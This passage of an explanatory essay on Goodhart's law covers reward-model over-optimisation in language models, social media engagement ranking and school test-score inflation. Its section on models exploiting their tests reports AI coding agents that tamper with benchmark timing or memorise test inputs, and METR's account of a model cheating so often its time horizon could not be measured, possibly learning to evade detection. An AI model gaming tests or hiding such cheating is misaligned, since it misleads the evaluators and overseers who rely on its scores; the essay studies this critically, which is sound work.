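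A school exam fits several rows of the table at once. Its scores depend partly on luck, it omits whatever the syllabus omits, few people would defend its exact weighting of marks, and teachers respond to it. A theorem that covered the exam would have to combine these features, and none of the models does. Even with such a theorem, deciding what to do would require a good deal of knowledge about the school. Even in Neth's simple world, which has one goal, one proxy and one constraint, maximising the proxy is harmful from (3, 3) and beneficial from (2, 2), and someone who can't measure y doesn't know which point they are starting from.

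## Over-optimisation in machine learning

Machine learning offers the cleanest test of a Goodhart-type regularity, because researchers can vary the optimisation pressure and measure a stand-in for the goal. They can copy a language model, optimise one copy lightly and another heavily, and score thousands of answers from each, whereas a school can't teach the same pupils twice, with low stakes and then with high stakes.

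In many of these experiments, the proxy is the score from a reward model. To build one, developers show raters two answers to the same prompt and record which one the raters prefer. They then train a model on thousands of these comparisons to give the preferred answers higher scores. The trained model can score answers that no rater has seen.

Developers can optimise against that score in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the unchanged language model writes n answers to each prompt, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust the model over many steps so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

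Researchers usually measure optimisation pressure by the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. For each answer, they divide its probability under the optimised model by its probability under the original and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the optimised model's answers, and it is 0 if the two models give every answer the same probability. If the original picks each of two answers half the time and the optimised model picks the first 90 per cent of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. For best-of-n sampling, the usual formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 5.9 for n = 1,000. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) notes that this formula is, strictly speaking, an upper bound on the divergence.

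### A reward model in place of people

Human judgments are expensive, and fitting a curve takes many of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used most of those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against each proxy and recorded the gold score during the optimisation.

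The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This is the strong form. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted one formula to each method:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Gold score peaks at | d = α ÷ 2β | d = e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score returns to its starting value at | d = α ÷ β | d = e^(α/β) |

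Roughly, α is how fast the gold score rises early on, and β is how strongly further optimisation reduces that gain. Gao and colleagues set the original model's average score to 0, so a negative score means optimisation has made the model worse overall.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. It returns to 0 when d is 5, which would take about 200 billion answers, so with these invented values nobody would ever reach net harm. Whatever the values of α and β, the formula puts the start of net harm at four times the KL divergence of the peak, and the formula for reinforcement learning puts it at about 7.4 times. These ratios apply elsewhere only if the formulas do, and the data may stop well short of the point where net harm would begin.

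Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, where the KL divergence is about 10, and report that the formula predicted the new results accurately. This is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to existing data, which many curves can achieve.

The curve is an average over many questions, and a single question can look different. One question was what is full of holes but still holds water. With n = 10, the chosen answer was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it was a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Most people would presumably prefer the sponge. The gold model is a proxy too, and Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves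 out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

### What carried over within the experiment

The same two formulas fitted proxies across a thousandfold range of sizes, with coefficients that changed smoothly with size. For best-of-n, both α and β followed roughly logarithmic trends. For reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for every size while β fell as the proxy got larger. Someone working in this set-up could therefore measure a few proxies and predict the peak gold score for another. Gao and colleagues excluded two even smaller proxies because they did barely better than chance and were off the trend.

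Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more data gave higher gold scores, but the coefficients varied less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size. Gao and colleagues also couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score itself.

KL divergence from the initial model isn't a consistent measure of optimisation pressure across methods. Reinforcement learning produces a much larger divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of improvement or over-optimisation. A model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises the divergence without improving performance, or it can change very slightly in just the way that exploits the proxy. A developer who found that performance under best-of-n peaked at a divergence of 6 would learn little about where to stop reinforcement learning on the same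 reward model.

In this experiment, the usual penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. For a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

They also tried to match the coefficients to the mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished. Selection on noise, which they connect with α, slows the rise of the gold score but can't make it fall if the noise is independent and follows a bell curve, as in the interview example. They attribute the fall, and so β, mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may always have been better in that data, so the proxy keeps giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping. This interpretation is reasonable,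 but they didn't test it separately.

If it is right, fresh labels should help. Suppose developers split a distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model before each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

The second term is the gain from retraining. It can't grow forever, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short.

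### Other models, other judges

Later researchers have repeated parts of this work in other set-ups. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. With no gold reward model either, the researchers measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. Somewhat to their surprise, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

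Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer an explanation for the early rise. Suppose the quality of answers follows a bell curve and someone picks the best of n. The winner is on average about √(2 log n) standard deviations better than a typical answer. The KL divergence is about log n, so the gain grows in proportion to its square root, which is d. Aouad and colleagues also prove that if the person choosing has only M comparisons to learn from, the gain can't exceed a ceiling that grows roughly with √(log M), however hard that person optimises.

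To test this, they used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score each proxy could reach followed the predicted form closely, with an R² (the share of variation a curve accounts for) of 0.97 to 0.99. R² fell to around 0.95 when they made the labels noisy. The growth is very slow, since multiplying M by 500 raises √(log M) only from about 2.5 to 3.6.

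The exact form is less certain than it appears from those numbers, because for the smallest proxy a curve in log M fits about as well. Aouad and colleagues also fitted two new coefficients in each setting. Their law describes the height of the peak but not how far the gold score falls afterwards. They leave human preferences and actual training of the language model to future work.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models on creative writing. Their reward models, or judges, compare two stories and pick the better one. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on votes on Reddit stories, labelled the training data for smaller judges and rated the results.

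In one run, between training steps 320 and 460, the writer's rating from its own small judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the gold judge fell from 803 to 501. These are Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The small judge would therefore pick the later version's stories over the earlier version's about 72 per cent of the time, but the gold judge would do so only about 15 per cent of the time. This is another example of the strong form, with different models, a different task and a different kind of reward model.

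A more accurate judge can train a worse writer, although Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons were equally robust. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reason before answering with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories, yet in seven of eight matched settings they produced writers with a lower peak gold rating. The two kinds of judge also had different training methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Within a single judge's training, the version with 79.2 per cent accuracy trained a better writer than a later version with 82.3 per cent.

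More optimisation pressure didn't always make results worse, either. When Raychev and colleagues weakened the penalty for moving away from the original model by a factor of 50, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122. Optimising less, as the earlier curves might suggest, would have lowered the gold rating here.

That standard also has problems. In one of the settings where writers did better after training under immediate judges, 94 per cent of the writer's stories at its peak began with the same line. When a different AI judge compared stories from the two kinds of training, those from training under immediate judges won only 42 of 80 comparisons, too close to half to show which kind was better. Raychev and colleagues fit some trends to model size, but they do not propose a law in terms of KL divergence because they could not fully reconstruct how the original analysis processed those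 measurements.

These experiments are stronger evidence for a recurring pattern than for a constant. Quality rose and then fell with several families of models and several kinds of judge. The values of α and β depend on the combination of proxy, data and method, and often can't be compared because one experiment measures quality in standard deviations of a gold score, another in win rates and another in Elo points.

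Even the shape has exceptions. Wahi notes that if a proxy always equals the goal plus 5, it gives every answer the wrong score but ranks them all correctly, so best-of-n sampling can't make things worse. Wahi also cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues, which found that choosing among sampled answers can produce steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, immediate decline, or a decline followed by improvement. In Wahi's earlier work, editing a system's instructions, without retraining any model, raised its pass rate with an automated judge from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent because the system had adopted vocabulary that the judge rated highly. Its precision in finding defects stayed the same, which fits the weak form.

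### Why the goal turns downwards

The experiments on language models don't show exactly why the fall happens, because nobody can write down the goal or list every possible behaviour. In *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) studied worlds small enough for both to be possible, such as a grid in which an agent moves from square to square.

A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Each policy is then a point in space, and the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction. The proxy and the goal are both rewards, so they are two directions with an angle between them.

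In a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, policies are points (x, y) where x and y are at least 0 and x + y is at most 4. The proxy is 2x + y and the goal is x + 2y, so their gradients are about 37 degrees apart. An optimiser starting at (1, 1) follows the steepest path up the proxy and reaches the edge x + y = 4 at about (2.33, 1.67), raising the goal from 3 to about 5.67. It can still raise the proxy by moving along the edge to (4, 0), but this trades y for x, and the goal falls to 4. Neth's world of happiness and beauty behaved in much the same way once the resources ran out.

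If the goal is 3x + 2y instead, the angle is only about 7 degrees, and the goal keeps rising all the way to (4, 0). Hitting a boundary therefore risks a fall in the goal but doesn't guarantee one, and the risk is greater when the angle is large. More pressure also means hitting more boundaries, each of which turns the path further from its original direction.

In 19.3 per cent of the cases tested by Karwowski and colleagues, optimising the proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it. They call this common but not universal. The figure counts any fall, however small, and it depends on how they made their proxies, by mixing the true reward with another random one in varying proportions. The result is evidence that a fall does not happen every time, but it does not show that about a fifth of the proxies in schools or companies will fail.

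The geometry also gives a stopping rule. A developer who knows that the angle between proxy and goal is at most θ should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its gain in open space. In the example, the gain is about 2.24 in open space and 0.71 along the edge. For θ = 37 degrees, the threshold is about 1.34, so the developer stops at the edge and avoids the fall. For θ = 7 degrees, it is about 0.27, so the developer can continue.

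This rule prevented every fall in their experiments, but it gave up considerable gains because it guards against the worst goal within the angle, and the real goal is usually less adverse. Suppose the developer in the example knows only that the angle is at most 37 degrees, and the goal is in fact 3x + 2y. Stopping at the edge gives 10.33 when carrying on would have given 12, a loss of about 14 per cent. In the experiments the average loss was between 10 and 44 per cent, depending on the environment. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. The method also fails if θ is too small, and in large systems the distances take a lot of computation to estimate. To have a reliable bound on the angle, a developer must already know quite a lot about the goal.

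### Models that exploit their tests

Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate the proxy, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could. By 2026, researchers were reporting many cases of reward hacking, particularly in programming, where automated tests often serve as the proxy.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for code that runs on graphics processors, describes AI agents that achieved fast times by interfering with the benchmark's measurements. The developers responded with stricter checks and an AI reviewer. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) instead tests similar code inside the kind of complete system that would use it. Scores on isolated code often correlate strongly with performance in use, but the two are not equivalent.

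Such cases show that exploitation happens, but not how much of a score comes from it. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *SpecBench* by writing two sets of tests for each of 30 programming tasks. The first set checked features one at a time, and an agent could see these tests and improve its program until they passed. The second set stayed hidden and checked the same features in combination. The hidden tests serve as the gold model, and the method resembles the usual check for overfitting.

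Nearly every agent did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. The worst gap between the two scores was 21 percentage points on tasks of under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks of over 25,000 lines. Task size was only loosely related to the gap, however (R² = 0.21). More capable models had smaller gaps. Letting an agent work for longer didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew.

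Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong. Some of it clearly is reward hacking, as when a program memorised the test inputs instead of doing the work. But a program can also pass simple tests and fail hard ones because combining features is difficult, which could explain why weaker models have larger gaps. A growing gap also doesn't establish the strong form, since the visible score may have risen while the hidden score stayed the same.

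Controlling the flaw separates these possibilities more cleanly. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (October 2026) describes four coding models that learn from a lenient evaluator with known weaknesses, while a strict evaluator audits their programs and never affects the reward. A program that passes the lenient evaluator but fails the strict one is a candidate for closer inspection.

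### One model, three time horizons

Exploitation can also spoil the measurements people use to judge a finished model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "50% time horizon". This is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It isn't how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

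In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI. It had detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. By cheating, METR means that a model improves its result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies, instead of solving the task as intended. The estimate depended enormously on what METR did with those attempts:

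| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model on the same tasks. The lowest comes from the usual rule, which counts cheating as failure and may underestimate ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it properly. Counting cheating as success can credit the model with tasks it could not have solved properly. Excluding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

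METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, to conclude that the model was probably not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

No choice of α and β would have helped METR. Gao and colleagues had a gold score for every answer, however the language model produced it, whereas METR had to decide which successes were real and could rule out only those where it detected cheating. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model. A lower rate in a later model wouldn't necessarily reassure METR either, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

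## Engagement ranking on social media

A platform has far more posts than any user could read, so a ranking system decides which ones appear first. For each user and post, it predicts how likely the user is to engage in various ways, for example by liking, replying to or sharing the post. A simple system then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. According to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), Twitter's system in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including reposts, replies and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

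Suppose a like is worth 1 point and a comment 30, whether the comment is a thank-you or an insult. A friend's holiday photo has a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a comment, so it scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. A provocative post about politics has a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 4 per cent chance of a comment, so it scores 0.05 + 1.2 = 1.25 and ranks above the photo.

Platforms use these actions as proxies because they can record them continuously for every user, whereas they rarely learn what users say they want. They treat what users do as evidence of what users want, on the assumption that people choose what they like. Platforms have no measure of user benefit comparable to the gold model that could score every answer in the reward-model experiments.

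### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed, the site's personalised list of posts, would favour interaction with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for well-being than interacting with people. He predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook.

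The company also had a less public motive. Drawing on internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that staff feared users might eventually leave. Metz, also working from internal documents, describes the new metric in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* as a quick response to this decline.

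Facebook called the metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned 1 point. A reaction emoji, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Further multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. In tests in August 2018, the change slowed the decline in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. According to one memo, users considered posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys by Facebook's data scientists that summer, many users felt their feeds had got worse. Internal researchers later wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", which the new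 formula rewarded.

Reaction emojis caused a similar problem. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) describes how the extra weight given to reactions applied to the angry face as well as the friendlier ones. According to the extract in Machine Learning Times, Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents, reports that a reaction was worth between 0 and 2 points by September 2020.

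Facebook's staff proposed other fixes, such as no longer boosting posts that the system predicted long chains of users would reshare. Facebook did this for civic and health information in spring 2020, after early tests had reduced the spread of false content. Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely but, according to an internal memo, would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021 the company announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

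Facebook spokesman Andy Stone told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of News Feed ranking, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to limit this.

The evidence does not establish that the episode did net harm. The stated goal was well-being, but the reported surveys asked about the quality of the feed. The proxy didn't exactly rise either, because comments kept falling, though more slowly. Some of the outside evidence is also hard to interpret. Hagey and Horwitz cite a 43 per cent increase in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but it covers the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which would have made people angry under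 any formula. Facebook's own researchers did think the formula was rewarding the wrong posts, and they had user surveys and content analysis to support them.

### A user in two minds

Facebook could have gone wrong even if it wanted exactly what Zuckerberg said it wanted. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform that cares only about its users' happiness but sees only their behaviour. They compare it to a host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest hoped the host would take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had contained salad.

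Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the impulsive self moves straight on to the next one with probability p. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. With probability q, the reflective self still wants more after an item. While it does, each item is worth v on average, compared with W for whatever else the user could be doing. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but the user stays until the impulsive self lets go. This gives

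expected session length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p).

In both formulas, the first term covers the items that the reflective self wants and the second covers the extra ones. Take v = 1.5 and W = 1:

| | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Content of more lasting interest (q ≈ 0.93, p = 0) | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
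| Content that is harder to put down (q = 0.9, p = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |

The changes in the last two rows look equally successful to a platform that records only session length, but one raises the user's benefit from 5 to 7 and the other cuts it to 1.

If p rises above 5/6, the benefit becomes negative and the user stops visiting. Engagement therefore climbs to 15 items and then suddenly drops to zero, a drop that Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". They prove that when a platform can vary only p, the value that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit.

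Content that is harder to put down may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v is 1.5 + 0.4p. The benefit rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, but later falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9 and sessions last nearly 19 items. The strong form with net harm can therefore occur even when the platform has good intentions throughout.

The model favors platforms by assuming that users know how much they will overindulge and stay away if a visit isn't worth it. Under this assumption, they never end up worse off than if the platform didn't exist, but someone who keeps expecting to stop after ten minutes can. The model also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, which is natural for potato chips but harder to defend for political posts.

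### What the ranking selects, and whether users want it

Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement ranking with what users said they wanted. They recruited 806 people in the United States over two weeks in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets in the engagement ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order.

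Tweets in the engagement-ranked feed were angrier than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations of the chronological feed's ratings. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Readers' judgments could be biased, so Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4 label the tweets, and the results were similar.

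However, engagement ranking does not make every kind of bad content more common. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default ranking to a chronological feed (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). These users spent substantially less time on both platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content there, but they saw less uncivil content on Facebook.

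The mixture also depends on the platform. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 100 posts in chronological and algorithmic feeds on X, formerly Twitter, in 2023. News organisations wrote 27 per cent of the posts in the chronological feeds but only 11 per cent in the algorithmic ones. Entertainment accounts gained most of that share, and conservative posts rose from 14.6 to 17.1 per cent of the total.

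In the study by Milli and colleagues, users had a slight preference for the tweets that the engagement ranking chose (0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted the political tweets it chose less (by 0.18). The ranking's tweets made them angrier (by 0.27) and a little happier (by 0.12).

Twitter's internal experiments had found that engagement ranking increases the time people spend on the site. So the proxy rises while users' stated satisfaction barely changes, which looks like the weak form. But comparing no engagement ranking with Twitter's full version tests only two levels of engagement ranking. Satisfaction might peak between them, as the gold score did in the language model experiments, and this design could not detect such a peak.

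In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues also ranked tweets by what people said they wanted, keeping the ten each person most wanted to see from the roughly twenty they had rated. The resulting feed was happier and less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement ranking. The drop in hostility came mostly from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

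People who stopped to think still wanted to see their opponents attacked, which makes it harder to blame divisive feeds on impulse alone. However, the pool of tweets was small and about half of it came from engagement ranking, so civil posts from the other side may have been scarce. In a variant of the ranking, when a person wanted several tweets equally, the researchers chose the less hostile ones. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. Better information about users' wishes may therefore give a better proxy for user satisfaction, but a platform that also cares about the effects on everyone else has to include those effects separately.

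### Political attitudes

The best-known complaint about engagement ranking is that it makes people hate their political opponents. Researchers call this affective polarisation and usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A feed full of angry posts does not necessarily have this effect, because people may forget what they read or already have firm opinions.

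*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) directly tested the effect of hostile posts on X, without the platform's cooperation. A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed, and a language model checked political posts for eight kinds of partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitude. Posts showing at least four counted as hostile. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. Then, for a week, it moved hostile posts down for some participants and added more for others.

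In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used the same technique on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned people to the normal feed or one of five alternatives. One promoted posts showing qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another did the same but also demoted insults and moral outrage. The other three each inserted one kind of content: posts that challenged stereotypes of the parties, posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats, or news from 95 credible outlets.

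| Experiment | Change to the feed | Participants and duration | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Default ranking to chronological, Facebook and Instagram | Consenting users, up to three months | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts, X | 727, ten days | 2.11 degrees warmer to the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts, X | 529, ten days | 2.48 degrees colder to the other party |
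| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological to algorithmic, or the reverse, X | 4,965, seven weeks | Switching on: policy and news views 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Switching off: none detected. Polarisation: none detected either way |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings, three platforms | 9,386, six months | Gap between ratings of own and other party 1.5 degrees smaller |

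The positive results are small and fairly uncertain. The estimated effect of showing fewer hostile posts is 2.11 degrees, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero. Piccardi and colleagues compare the estimate to about three years of the long-term rise in polarisation in the United States, which makes it sound larger. Reducing hostile posts also lowered anger by about 5 points out of 100 while people were scrolling, but the survey afterwards showed no significant difference.

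Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 and suggest that this line of research may be replicating. But one figure measures warmth towards the opposing party, and the other measures the gap in warmth between the two parties, which shrank partly because people became cooler towards their own. All five alternatives moved polarisation in the same direction, which is encouraging, although only two of the individual effects were statistically significant.

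Gauthier and colleagues suggest that switching to a chronological feed had no effect on Facebook and Instagram because the ranking had already influenced whom people followed. In their experiment, people who switched to X's algorithmic feed started following more conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in a chronological feed too. If this explanation is right, reducing optimisation pressure may not restore the earlier state, and a chronological feed does not show what people would see if the algorithm had never influenced whom they followed. But only 24 per cent of participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment. They had chosen it, and they may have reacted differently from other users for reasons the researchers couldn't observe.

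A simpler explanation for some of the difference is that a chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook it reduced incivility but increased untrustworthy content, and the effects of these two changes could offset each other. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts they expected to matter.

None of these attitude effects by itself measures user benefit. The shift to the right on X shows that ranking can influence opinions, but whether it was good or bad for anyone depends on the merits of those opinions. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being in either direction. Stray and colleagues found none either, and their alternatives slightly worsened users' reported experience of the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Adding news reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations, which someone who wants a less divided country might welcome, but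 it worsened reported experience by 0.068.

### A failed proxy or a different goal?

Facebook made nearly all of its $86 billion revenue in 2020 by selling users' attention to advertisers. If its owners want revenue and engagement brings revenue, then engagement is a good proxy for what they want. In that case, a user who regrets spending the evening on Facebook has a conflict of interest with the owners rather than evidence that their proxy failed. This ambiguity did not arise in the reward-model experiments, because the researchers had no separate reason to want a high proxy score.

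Kleinberg and colleagues separate the two problems by assuming that their platform has no interest in profit. Such a platform needs better information. For example, it could ask a sample of users whether their time was well spent to learn which content prolongs sessions without making them more worthwhile. The same information might not help users of a platform that wants only revenue, and its owners could even use it to find content that is harder to put down. Those users need something that changes what is profitable, such as regulation, a competitor they can easily move to, or a subscription they will cancel if unhappy.

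A proxy can also fail owners who care only about money. In the example above, raising p from 0.8 to 0.85 makes the user quit. A platform that judged the change by session length over a few days, before users had noticed the difference, would adopt it and lose them. Longer experiments that measure who comes back would serve the platform better. One Facebook employee argued similarly in an internal training video that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

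The evidence on Facebook fits a mixture of these. Zuckerberg publicly accepted a fall in time spent, which a company interested only in short-term engagement would presumably have avoided. Yet when staff reported that part of the formula was spreading false and divisive content, he would not remove that part everywhere if doing so lowered MSI too much. The memo is consistent both with the company valuing interactions for their own sake and with Zuckerberg still believing that MSI measured something good for users.

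The size of the conflict is easier to investigate. If a platform has already tuned its ranking to keep people there for as long as possible, any change made for another reason should reduce the time they spend. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the alternative rankings reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. For comparison, Piccardi and colleagues studied participants who averaged about 44 minutes a day on X. They found no significant change in engagement, though there were fewer reposts and likes when there were fewer hostile posts.

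So a platform might lose little or nothing by reducing hostility, and X's existing ranking may not have maximized engagement. This is some evidence against the view that the business model makes divisive feeds unavoidable. It isn't decisive, because the extensions worked only in desktop browsers and time on the site is only a proxy for revenue.

### When creators adapt

The experiments on users leave out the people who write the posts. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new MSI formula rewarded divisive posts. One of BuzzFeed's successes was a list of things that almost all white people are supposedly guilty of saying. It received 16,000 comments, many attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. The formula gave significant comments like these 30 points each. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad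 content or underperform".

Political parties adapted too. Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated it had shifted from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80 per cent negative, explicitly because of the change. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. This is an example of the adversarial mechanism. BuzzFeed had a reason to complain because it had lost traffic, and a party may find it convenient to blame an algorithm for its tone. But admitting to a more negative campaign is unflattering, which makes the parties' accounts somewhat more credible.

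Experiments that change the feeds of a few thousand readers can't measure how ranking affects what people write. A politician who writes angry posts to rank higher sends them to everyone, including readers with chronological feeds. If ranking has made all posts angrier, both groups see the angrier posts, so comparing the groups misses that part of the harm. The lack of an effect in the Facebook and Instagram experiments therefore doesn't rule out that ranking influences politics by changing what politicians and publishers write.

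Stray and colleagues expect their alternative rankings to work better if a whole platform adopted them, because politicians and journalists would then have a reason to be more constructive. That could happen, but creators would be responding to a classifier's scores for compassion and reasoning, and some might learn to put the same attack in gentler words. The six months of data can't show which would happen, because almost none of a creator's audience was in the experiment, so creators had no reason to change what they posted. Finding out would require changing the ranking for a creator's whole audience, perhaps for one country or language at a time, and then watching what creators post.

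## Test scores under school accountability

Under school accountability, an authority rewards or penalises schools according to their pupils' test scores. In the United States, a school with persistently low scores may have to replace its staff or close, and some districts hold back pupils who fail.

*Score inflation* is a gain on a rewarded test that does not appear on another test of the same subject. Giving the same pupils a second test with no consequences attached can reveal it, because pupils who have learned more mathematics should do better on both. If a school's average rises by 10 points on the rewarded test but only 4 on a comparable test without rewards, 6 points of the gain are inflation. Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago* calls inflation one of the most serious criticisms of high-stakes testing, meaning tests with consequences for pupils, teachers or schools. The second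 test is also a proxy, like the gold reward model in the machine-learning experiments, but teachers have much less reason to prepare pupils for it.

### How a score can outrun learning

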